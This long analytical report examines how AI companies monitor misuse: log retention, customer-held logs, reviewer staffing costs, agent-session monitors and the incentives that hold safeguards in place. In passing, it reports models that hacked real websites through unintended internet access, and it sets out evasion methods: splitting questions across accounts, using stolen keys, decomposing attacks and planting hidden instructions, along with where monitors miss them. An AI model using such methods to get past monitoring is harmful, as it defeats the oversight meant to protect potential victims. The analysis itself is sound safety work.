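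At a hypothetical service with a million accounts, 1% of ordinary accounts ask about software weaknesses in any month, 1% ask about remote access, and 1% ask what security tools detect. The company would have to check 10,000 accounts if it investigated everyone who asked the first question. If the three questions were unrelated, only about one ordinary account would ask all three, because 1% × 1% × 1% is one in a million. The questions are related, though, since professional security testers ask all of them, so the number might be several hundred. A small team could check that many, but the company can only find them if it has kept the earlier conversations.

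An attacker can get around this by opening three accounts and asking one question from each. The company then needs something that connects the accounts, such as a shared payment card or the same target's name in all three conversations.

Even a trustworthy customer's traffic can contain an attack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from businesses. A thief using a bank's access key looks like a bank employee unless Anthropic can compare the thief's requests with the bank's normal use of the model.

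Logs also help a company investigate when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a case in which a few contractors found a way to get an access key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Without the logs, it would have had to rely on the contractors' own account of what they had done.

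But logs are only useful if somebody looks at them. Mowshowitz points out that during one of Anthropic's own evaluations, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Thirty days is also a short time for catching a patient attacker. If someone asks one question a week for ten weeks, the stored logs never contain more than five of the questions at once, unless an early one is flagged. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

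It isn't clear how much misuse Anthropic caught because of the June rule. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of malicious use between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Fable had been available for only about two of those nine months, and attackers may have avoided it because of its strict classifiers. Still, the rule did not cover the models that attackers were using, and Anthropic continued to offer zero retention on those.

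### From the rule to the exemption

The rule came out of several months of internal work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that on March 29 staff sent the company's leaders a report about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. On May 5 Anthropic said it was starting a major project to change retention for certain future models. It decided not to set a public deadline, because it thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure.

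The rule covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that people on consumer plans would notice no change, because the company already kept their conversations for safety purposes. Anthropic promised business customers that its employees could read a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also promised that only a small group of approved reviewers would have access, using software that prevented copying and recorded each viewing in a log they couldn't alter.

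On June 10, Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 over concerns about customer data and confidential information while its lawyers examined Anthropic's new terms. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, and accounts differ on how strict the limit was. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes it as a temporary ban. Microsoft was also one of the cloud companies through which Anthropic sold the model.

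The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret test questions.

Customers also got conflicting information about where their data would go. Anthropic wrote on its help page that logs from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, would stay in the customer's Amazon environment. But Amazon announced that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary," according to TomAnthony's forum post *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. That difference could determine whether a bank that has told regulators which companies hold its data may use the model.

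Anthropic kept the rule through the summer, including after Fable 5 returned on July 1 from its government-ordered withdrawal. In its August risk report, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. It also expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)."

On August 19 OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, said it would keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI said some other providers' retention requirements conflicted with customers' security obligations, an obvious reference to Anthropic.

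The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm press reports that the company would let customers hold their own logs, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the system for doing this, together with Fable 5.1. It said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until EFS was ready. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

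The first customers got EFS on November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Some businesses may therefore have used Anthropic's strongest public models for nearly three months with no stored logs.

The live classifiers stayed on throughout. Anthropic says the exemption affects only the storage and later review of data, and that its usage policy still applies to all traffic. It also says it may withdraw the exemption, for instance if it finds misuse. The exemption is limited to customers' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their own business customers.

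### How the two new systems work

Under EFS, a customer can have its prompts and outputs saved in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When the software finds something, it alerts the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. Customers can choose which of these options to use. For example, one might store its own logs but still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations.

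OpenAI's design is similar, but OpenAI learns a little more from each alert. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the conversations in an appeal.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | No stored logs |
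|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the logs | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI using the customer's keys | Nobody |
| Who sees alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity | The provider, from live checks only |
| Who reviews flagged text | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares it | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own records |
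| Who pays | Mostly Anthropic | The customer for storage and review; Anthropic for the monitoring software | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| What the provider can link across customers | Potentially all stored conversations | Not disclosed | Alert types; anything more is not disclosed | Account details and live flags |

The last row matters most for catching an attacker who spreads questions over several accounts. For example, a thief could steal keys from a bank, a hospital and a law firm, and ask one question through each. If Anthropic holds all three sets of logs, it can search them together. If each set is in a different customer's cloud, the monitoring software would need permission to compare them, and the bank may not want its data combined with a law firm's. The software could compare short coded summaries instead of the text, but neither company has said whether its system does this.

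Sending alerts to customers works well when a bank's employee is misusing the model or a thief has the bank's key, because the bank's security team knows its own staff and wants to stop the abuse. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker learns from the alert what the software detected. OpenAI would at least see the type and severity of the alert. Anthropic could reduce the danger by offering EFS only to well-known businesses, but it is working to extend the system to other companies' products, whose users it may know little about.

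A customer that controls the storage and the keys might also be able to delete its logs or lock the software out. An intruder who has taken over the customer's cloud account might be able to do the same, even though the logs should help catch such intruders. Anthropic could suspend a customer whose logs stopped arriving, but it hasn't publicly explained how it would handle this.

Both companies stress that their staff can't read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that their software still has to decrypt the text to search it for signs of an attack. The encryption protects customers from a curious employee or a stolen disk, but they still have to trust the monitoring software and the company that wrote it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify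 something as unsafe. OpenAI promised a technical paper in September, but it does not appear to have published one.

Both designs also depend on software to do more of the investigating. Under the June rule, an Anthropic investigator could follow a suspicious account through its conversations and then look for similar ones elsewhere. EFS requires no review by Anthropic's staff. But Anthropic's roadmap aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help by January 1, 2027, and at first only for possible cyberattacks on some of its products. For now, customers' staff have to do much of the investigating.

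This also moves some of the cost to customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but a customer that stores its own logs pays its cloud provider to store, read and write the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." A smaller company may not have the staff that a large bank already employs for this kind of work, so its alerts may go unread (the next section looks at what reviewers add).

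### Did the rule cost Anthropic sales?

The rule almost certainly lost Anthropic some business. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt it. Anthropic puts it more mildly, saying that many regulated businesses found retention "difficult."

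Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for the sales it lost, though Mowshowitz notes that it discusses Fable's retention problems in its share-offering filing. One percent of its third-quarter revenue was $170 million, so losing even a small share of sales would have cost far more than storing the logs.

Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is weak evidence of the log requirement's effect, because so much else happened around the same time. Mowshowitz also lists disappointment with the company's Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. Fable 5 had been off the market for most of its first three weeks, and its classifiers were blocking many harmless requests. The September release doesn't help separate these causes, because Anthropic changed its prices, classifiers and retention terms together.

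Customers who refused Fable could keep using older Claude models with zero retention, so Anthropic did not necessarily lose all their business. For example, if a law firm that would have spent $10 million a year on Fable spent $7 million on Opus instead, the rule would cost Anthropic $3 million a year in revenue. If the firm moved all its work to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose the full $10 million.

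### A concession or a better design?

The case that Anthropic gave up a safeguard to protect sales rests mainly on the timing. In August it called the retention rule essential and warned that competitors might not follow. Days later its main competitor advertised zero retention, and within three weeks of the risk report Anthropic had offered eligible customers an exemption. In the announcement that CX Today quotes, Anthropic presented its changes as a response to customer feedback on its prices, retention rule and safeguards. It was also weeks away from filing to go public.

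However, OpenAI's announcement can't have prompted the work on EFS. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, which summarizes a press report from August, says Anthropic had spent months developing the option with customers in highly regulated industries. More than 100 customers took part, including some of the largest US banks. At most, OpenAI's preview affected when Anthropic announced the plan and how generous it was in the meantime.

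The customers' objections were also reasonable. Many regulated businesses work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and their own staff are already trained and cleared to handle them. If another company holds such data, the business has to revise contracts and notify clients. Keeping logs also creates a legal risk. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for a copyright lawsuit, even ones users had erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

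The safer rule depends partly on where customers go if they refuse it. In an invented example, 100 customers want zero retention, and each will have one serious case of misuse that the live classifiers miss. Under the June rule, 40 accept retention, and Anthropic catches 80% of their cases from its logs. Under EFS, 90 accept, but the system catches only half of their cases because it can't compare customers or because some alerts go unread. Under the temporary exemption, all 100 use Fable, and Anthropic catches none of the cases later. The table counts the cases missed on the most capable models.

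| Arrangement | Those who refuse stay on older Claude models | Those who refuse move to an equally strong rival without logs |
|---|---|---|
| June rule | 8 | 68 |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | 45 | 55 |
| Temporary exemption | 100 | 100 |

If customers who refuse stay on weaker models, the June rule is much safer, because it keeps the strongest model away from anyone Anthropic can't monitor. If they switch to an equally strong model without logs, the June rule mostly moves the problem to another company, and EFS does somewhat better. The result is sensitive to the detection rates, which are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much the real system catches. If EFS caught only a third of cases, it would miss 70 in the right-hand column and lose its advantage.

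OpenAI made the right-hand column more realistic by offering zero retention, which weakened both the commercial and safety arguments for Anthropic's rule. If Private Safety Processing works, OpenAI will do some monitoring of the customers who leave Anthropic, which makes their departure less dangerous. Both companies would then be watching for patterns in traffic that neither could examine over time before June, and this may be partly because of Anthropic's rule.

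The temporary exemption is much harder to defend as a safety improvement. Anthropic could have asked these customers to stay on older models for a few more months, as it had since June. Instead, it let them use its strongest public models without the stored logs it had called essential in August, most plausibly because it wanted their business. The added risk may have been small, since existing ZDR customers are probably less likely than average to misuse a model deliberately and the live classifiers still check their traffic. But for customers not yet on EFS, Anthropic still cannot search past traffic for an attack spread over several weeks, including one by somebody using a stolen key.

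## What is lost when fewer people review and investigate flagged use?

Software does most of the monitoring at AI companies, and Anthropic's new system for businesses sends alerts to the customers' security staff. But AI companies still employ people to decide cases that software can't settle. A reviewer may spend only minutes checking whether a flagged conversation breaks the rules, while an investigator may spend days working out who is behind a group of accounts and what they want. The cost of both jobs is mostly pay, which a company can cut much faster than its computing bill.

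### What investigators find

Anthropic's best-known investigation began in mid-September 2025, when the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to the account it published that November, hackers were using the tool to try to break into about 30 organizations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

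Blocking some of those requests with a classifier would have slowed the hackers, but it wouldn't have warned the victims. Investigators had to identify the hackers' accounts and the organizations under attack. Anthropic said its investigators used Claude heavily to analyze the data, so even this work was partly automated.

Some evidence of misuse lies outside the company's own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-written social media posts and led to a self-described expert community in Israel. The community's website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favorably. Asking ChatGPT to write a post about such an index is harmless in itself. The deception lay in who was asking and how they used the text elsewhere, which a classifier can't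 detect from the request. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so OpenAI may not have prevented much harm in this case.

Investigators also recognize people they have dealt with before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the example of a golf-themed opening message from a "pig butchering" network that OpenAI had first reported in 2025. (In this kind of scam, the criminal befriends the victim before proposing a fake investment.) A new team could read the old report but would not know the many details left out of it.

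The same report covers romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Although reports like this are good evidence of what investigators can do, they give little indication of how much abuse investigators miss. If a company published ten cases one year and five the next, the drop could reflect less abuse or fewer investigators.

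### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning," according to a lawsuit cited in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Authorities say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home and five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

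Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had considered a ban and a police referral, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off the service, because she used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

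People disagree about who decided not to call the police. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to him, that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision, and that public relations played no role. The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees considered alerting the authorities, a weaker claim than the one in the complaints.

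The software flagged the right person and someone read the conversations eight months before the shooting, so a shortage of reviewers wasn't the main problem in either version of events. The reviewers either applied a rule that was too strict, if OpenAI is right, or made the right recommendation but had no power to act on it, if the plaintiffs are right. More staff might have helped to find the second account, though OpenAI hasn't explained why its system missed it.

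OpenAI has since loosened the rule. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will treat a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to flag violence, and a direct contact with Canadian police. British Columbia's government says OpenAI had to ask it for the police force's contact details two days after the shooting.

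A looser rule creates more work for reviewers, because more cases become borderline and each one takes longer to judge. Canada's AI minister also asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Doing this by hand could take about as many hours as the first review.

OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any particular statistic.

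Mistakes at this stage can be serious. In one case that OpenAI cites as a success, police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should prioritize openness from AI companies over more police referrals.

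The police can't easily do this work themselves because they don't know which conversations to ask for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, OpenAI made over seven times as many referrals on its own initiative.

### Six thousand reviewers or sixty

A large chatbot could need thousands of people to review every flagged conversation. Suppose that it handles a billion conversations a day, that its classifiers flag 0.05% of them, and that each flag takes five minutes to review. These are illustrative round numbers, not figures from any company. The classifiers would produce 500,000 flags a day, which would take about 41,700 hours to review. If each person reviewed flags for seven hours a day, the service would need about 6,000 reviewers on duty every day.

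Most of those flags would be false. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, or 10,000 a day, and the classifiers catch 90% of them, then 9,000 of the 500,000 flags are real. That is about one in 56, compared with one in twelve at the smaller service imagined earlier, where abuse was ten times as common.

The table shows what happens if the company reviews only a random sample. It assumes that an hour of review costs $40, including overheads.

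| Share of flags reviewed | Flags read per day | Reviewers on duty | Cost per year | Real cases a person sees per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | 5,952 | $608 million | 9,000 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 595 | $61 million | 900 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 60 | $6 million | 90 |

Reviewing every flagged conversation would cost about 1.2% of OpenAI's revenue, which had reached a rate of $50 billion a year in September 2026. The company could afford that, but most of the money would pay people to read harmless conversations, so a manager looking for savings would notice it. Reviewing only 1% of flagged conversations would save about $600 million a year, and the classifiers would still run on all the traffic.

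The company must then decide what to do with the 495,000 flags that nobody reads. If it ignores them, it does nothing about 8,910 harmful conversations a day, except those the live classifiers have already blocked. If it automatically bans every flagged user, it bans hundreds of thousands of innocent people a day. Small sanctions are a compromise. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A novelist whose chat ends by mistake can start another, so ending a chat requires much less certainty than banning the user or calling the police.

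It is hard to say how close real companies are to either end of the table. O'Leary's letter and OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety both describe human review without saying how many people do it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions "human oversight" but gives no staff numbers, and leaves the detailed data to separate spreadsheets. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards before it launched Fable 5, but didn't give the starting number. The headline figures on OpenAI's transparency page count government requests and child safety reports, so they wouldn't show it if the company halved the number of people reviewing fraud.

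### Why long sessions cost more to monitor

Five minutes is enough time to review a short chat, but AI agents now work through tasks that run to dozens of messages. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In one, the user asks for a company's employee portal, then has the agent draft a message that appears to come from the IT department, open an email account and send the message to employees. The agent collects the passwords that come back, logs in and sends the stolen data to the user. Most of these steps could be part of an ordinary job. The agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the theft at message 68.

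A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of attacks that users had split up in this way. A monitor that reread the whole conversation at every step caught 96%, but it used far more computing. For *N* messages of *t* tokens each, the two monitors read:

Each message once: *N* × *t*

The whole history at every step: *t* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *t* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2

In a session of 50 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 50,000 tokens. Rereading the whole history with each new message raises that to 1,275,000, or about 25 times as many. Doubling the session to 100 messages doubles the total for single reading to 100,000 tokens but roughly quadruples the total for rereading to 5,050,000. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, monitoring the 50-message session costs half a cent with single reading and about 13 cents with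 rereading. For a million such sessions a day, the difference is about $45 million a year.

The gap is usually smaller in practice. Pramod and colleagues note that it depends on the length of real messages and how often the monitor runs, and a provider can also save and reuse some of the computation from earlier messages. A monitor that rereads the history only after every tenth message reads 150,000 tokens, three times the minimum, but it can miss the period between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In the split-up attacks, that period typically lasted about 10 messages, so one check would usually fall within it. In attacks where the agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email, the period was typically two messages, so a check would fall within it only about one time in five.

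A person would need about two and a half hours to read 50,000 tokens. At $40 an hour, that costs $100, nearly 800 times as much as the thorough monitor. Nobody will review long agent sessions in full at scale, so reviewers have to rely on summaries and excerpts that software picks out.

Monitoring is also more important in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety behavior can get worse as an interaction gets longer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The model's training therefore provides the least protection in long sessions, which are also the most expensive to monitor.

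Monitors aren't yet accurate enough to solve the staffing problem. The catch rates of 78% and 96% were measured with monitors allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless sessions, which is 200 times the flag rate in the chatbot example. At a billion sessions a day, that rate would produce about 100 million false flags, and a service would need 1.2 million people to read them. With a false-flag limit low enough for a real service, the monitors would catch fewer attacks, but the published results don't show how many fewer.

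### Clouds and cheap hosts

A developer's investigators can work only with data they receive. Many businesses rent models through a cloud company, and AWS's *Data retention*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, describes who kept the records on that service in June 2026. For most models, including older versions of Claude, Amazon could keep prompts and answers to look for abuse, but the developer did not receive them. Under a zero data retention setting, neither company stored anything. Customers had to share their data with Anthropic only when they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since relaxed that rule.

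If the hackers of September 2025 had used Claude through Amazon on the usual terms, Anthropic's investigators would have had no conversations to search. Amazon might have noticed the attack, and unlike Anthropic, it can watch a customer who switches between models from different developers. But it can't see what the same customer does on Anthropic's own service. An attacker who uses two clouds and a direct account leaves a partial record with each of three companies, and their staff would have to contact one another to combine the records.

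The rules could also leave a gap in the record of a single suspicious session. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 and the customer sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, the older model's rules applied to the answer, so Anthropic did not receive it. An investigator could see what the user had asked for but not how much the weaker model had helped.

With open-weight models, the developer normally sees none of the traffic. The company that hosts the model can monitor it, but human review may cost more than the host can afford. On the assumptions used above, review costs $3.33 per flag, or about 0.17 cents per conversation spread over all traffic. If a host charges 40 cents per million tokens and an average conversation uses 5,000 tokens, it earns 0.2 cents per conversation, and reviewing every flag would take 83% of its revenue before computing costs. A host in that position can review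 a tiny sample, rely on software or do nothing.

Shared tools reduce this cost for small companies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with practical resources for developers, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A host that uses such a tool can avoid building its own detector, but it still needs somebody to deal with what the tool finds. A user who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no host. Reviewers at AI companies therefore matter most for kinds of abuse that need a more capable model than the attacker could run alone.

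### How much of the work can AI take over?

AI can probably do most of the sorting. Suppose a language model reads all 500,000 flags in the chatbot example and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. It would pass on 8,100 real cases and 4,910 false ones. About 155 people could review those 13,010 flags, instead of the 6,000 needed to review them all, and most of what they read would be real abuse. Even at $2 per million tokens and 5,000 tokens per flag, the model would cost $5,000 a day to read every flag, compared with nearly $1.7 million for human reviewers.

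Having a model sort the flags first is much better than cutting staff and leaving the rest of the system alone. Sixty people see about 3,100 real cases a day when they read sorted flags, compared with 90 when they read a random 1% of all flags. In Meta's tests, AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, which suggests that models can already do routine review well, although those tests covered public posts rather than private conversations with a model.

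Child safety reports show how much can be automated when the rule is clear. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI says several reports can concern the same user or image, so the number of offenders may be lower. Software can match a picture's hash without judging anyone's intentions, but it can't use such matching to tell whether an angry teenager means what he types.

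In the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used, monitors based on most of the models flagged between 28% and 48% of the sessions in which an agent refused a request at the first harmful step. These flags count as false in the study because the agent caused no harm. A company might still want to know about a user who keeps making such requests, but someone has to decide whether that user is dangerous, curious or testing the system.

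Monitors can also fail completely when the type of attack changes. One monitor that looked for harmful intent in the whole conversation was very good at finding attacks split into smaller parts, but hardly better than chance at finding hidden instructions. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's own actions instead, it separated harmful from harmless sessions almost perfectly. The fix was easy, but only once someone had discovered the failure. In a company, an investigator or engineer usually makes that discovery, and a team that only processes flags won't find attacks that never trigger one.

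The staff who check the software's decisions are therefore more valuable than one would expect from their number, and they are easy to cut. In the example, the language model dismisses about 487,000 flags a day, of which 900, or one in 541, are real. One person can check 84 flags a day, so a team of 60 checking dismissed flags at random would find about nine real cases a day. If attackers discovered a trick that tripled the number of missed cases, the team would soon be finding 28 a day and would know that something had changed. One person working alone would go from finding about one real case a week to one every two days, and might need weeks to be sure that the increase wasn't chance. If the company cut that last position too, it would save a salary, but its own statistics would not show the increase in missed cases.

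People who read flags can also object to what their employer does with them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it." Employees have that conflict of interest, but they can still argue with a manager, speak to a journalist or testify in court. OpenAI employees read Van Rootselaar's conversations and disagreed about whether to call the police, and the public later learned of their debate. If software had dismissed the flag in June 2025, that debate would not have happened.

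## What holds a company to its safeguards when no law requires them?

An employee who reviews flagged conversations can object to a cut to safeguards but can't prevent it. Customers might prevent it by taking their money elsewhere, and directors might by refusing to approve it. A company may also hesitate to break a published promise.

### Advertisers left X

Advertising brought Twitter about $4.5 billion in 2021, its last full year before Elon Musk bought it. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, which would be more than $2 billion a year measured against the 2021 total. Over roughly the same period, X's trust and safety staff shrank by 1,213 people. Even if each had cost $150,000 a year, X would have saved only about $180 million a year.

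Advertisers had other reasons to leave, including Musk's posts and the impostors who bought verification badges, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from weaker moderation. But if weaker moderation caused even a tenth of it, X lost more money from the cuts than it saved.

X did not rebuild its safety teams in response to the lost revenue. It offered advertisers tools to keep their ads away from offensive posts. These tools protect brands but leave the posts visible to the people they target. In August 2024, X sued an advertisers' association and several large brands, accusing them of an illegal boycott. X did announce plans in January 2024 to hire 100 moderators, shortly before its chief executive had to testify to the US Senate about child safety.

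Advertisers have much less influence over AI companies. They supply around 2% of OpenAI's revenue, so the company could survive a complete boycott. Their ads also appear in private conversations, so they are less likely to be screenshotted next to a stranger's abuse.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photos of real women, and sometimes minors, to remove most of their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, and about a week later it said it would block such edits of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations.

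xAI does not appear to have published a figure for what the scandal cost it. Investors don't seem to have been put off. On January 6, while the images were still spreading, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, which was $5 billion more than its target. SpaceX bought it the following month. xAI's first restriction even gave some users a reason to subscribe.

Public anger probably sped up the fix. But public pressure had an unusually good chance of working here, because anyone could see the images and tell which company's model had made them. If a chatbot writes a better script for a fraudster, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

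### What business customers and insurers ask for

Large businesses ask AI providers for evidence of good practice. Anthropic (2025) lists some of what it offers them in its Transparency Hub, including certification under an international standard for managing AI, security assessments by outside firms, and logs that let a customer see how its own staff use the model. This evidence helps a bank decide whether its data will be safe, but the bank can't use it to find out how many of Anthropic's other customers are using the model to help them commit fraud.

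Many of Anthropic's big customers opposed its rule on storing prompts, a safeguard that affected them directly. But some of them helped design the replacement, so business customers seem willing to support monitoring that protects them, particularly if they control it.

Insurers could in principle put more pressure on companies to maintain safeguards, since they can charge careless ones more. So far, many seem to prefer to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A few specialists do offer AI coverage. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard.

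An insurer also cares only about harm it might have to pay for. If a court is unlikely to hold an AI provider responsible for a customer's crime, better abuse monitoring won't reduce expected claims by much, so the insurer has little reason to offer a discount for it.

### Why buyers rarely notice a weaker safeguard

A business might want to check that its provider's weapons classifier is as strong as it was last year. At the rates at which paid attackers broke through Anthropic's oldest and newest systems, the business would need about 160,000 attempts to tell the two apart, and the provider might well ban its account before it finished. Those attempts would produce about three successes against the weaker system and one against the stronger.

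Larger changes are easier to detect. If a fraud classifier that used to catch 90% of harmful requests now catches 60%, 50 test requests will produce about 20 misses instead of five. But this tests only the live classifier, not the review of flagged conversations. When a flag leads to no action, the customer can't tell whether a reviewer read the conversation and dismissed the flag or nobody looked at it.

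Even a buyer who knew exactly what safeguards each provider had might choose the weaker ones. For example, a safeguard might cost a business $10,000 a year in higher prices and blocked work, but prevent $2,000 of harm to that business and $100,000 of harm to other people. Society gains $92,000 from the safeguard, but the business loses $8,000, so it would rather buy from a provider without it. The other people are not customers of either provider, so they cannot push for the safeguard by canceling a contract.

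### What three AI companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling models that could cause severe harm. Anthropic makes the most specific promise about a runtime safeguard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keeping "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company also promises to keep looking for jailbreaks, using its own testers, rewards for outsiders and intelligence about attackers.

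This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it sets a low minimum. Attackers succeeded nearly four times as often against the oldest classifiers as against the newest, so Anthropic could give up most of its recent progress and still match its "initial" system. It also says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time." That might mean its safeguards can never be weaker than its best system so far, or only that they must at least match the 2025 level.

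Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic handles fraud and most other abuse under its usage policy, and its list of dangerous capabilities has no separate entry for hacking by customers. The scaling policy also sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum storage period for customers' logs. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must ensure that the work gets "sufficient resources," but the policy doesn't define the term. For its own AI development, Anthropic does plan to keep and analyze logs of all critical activity once its models can automate AI research.

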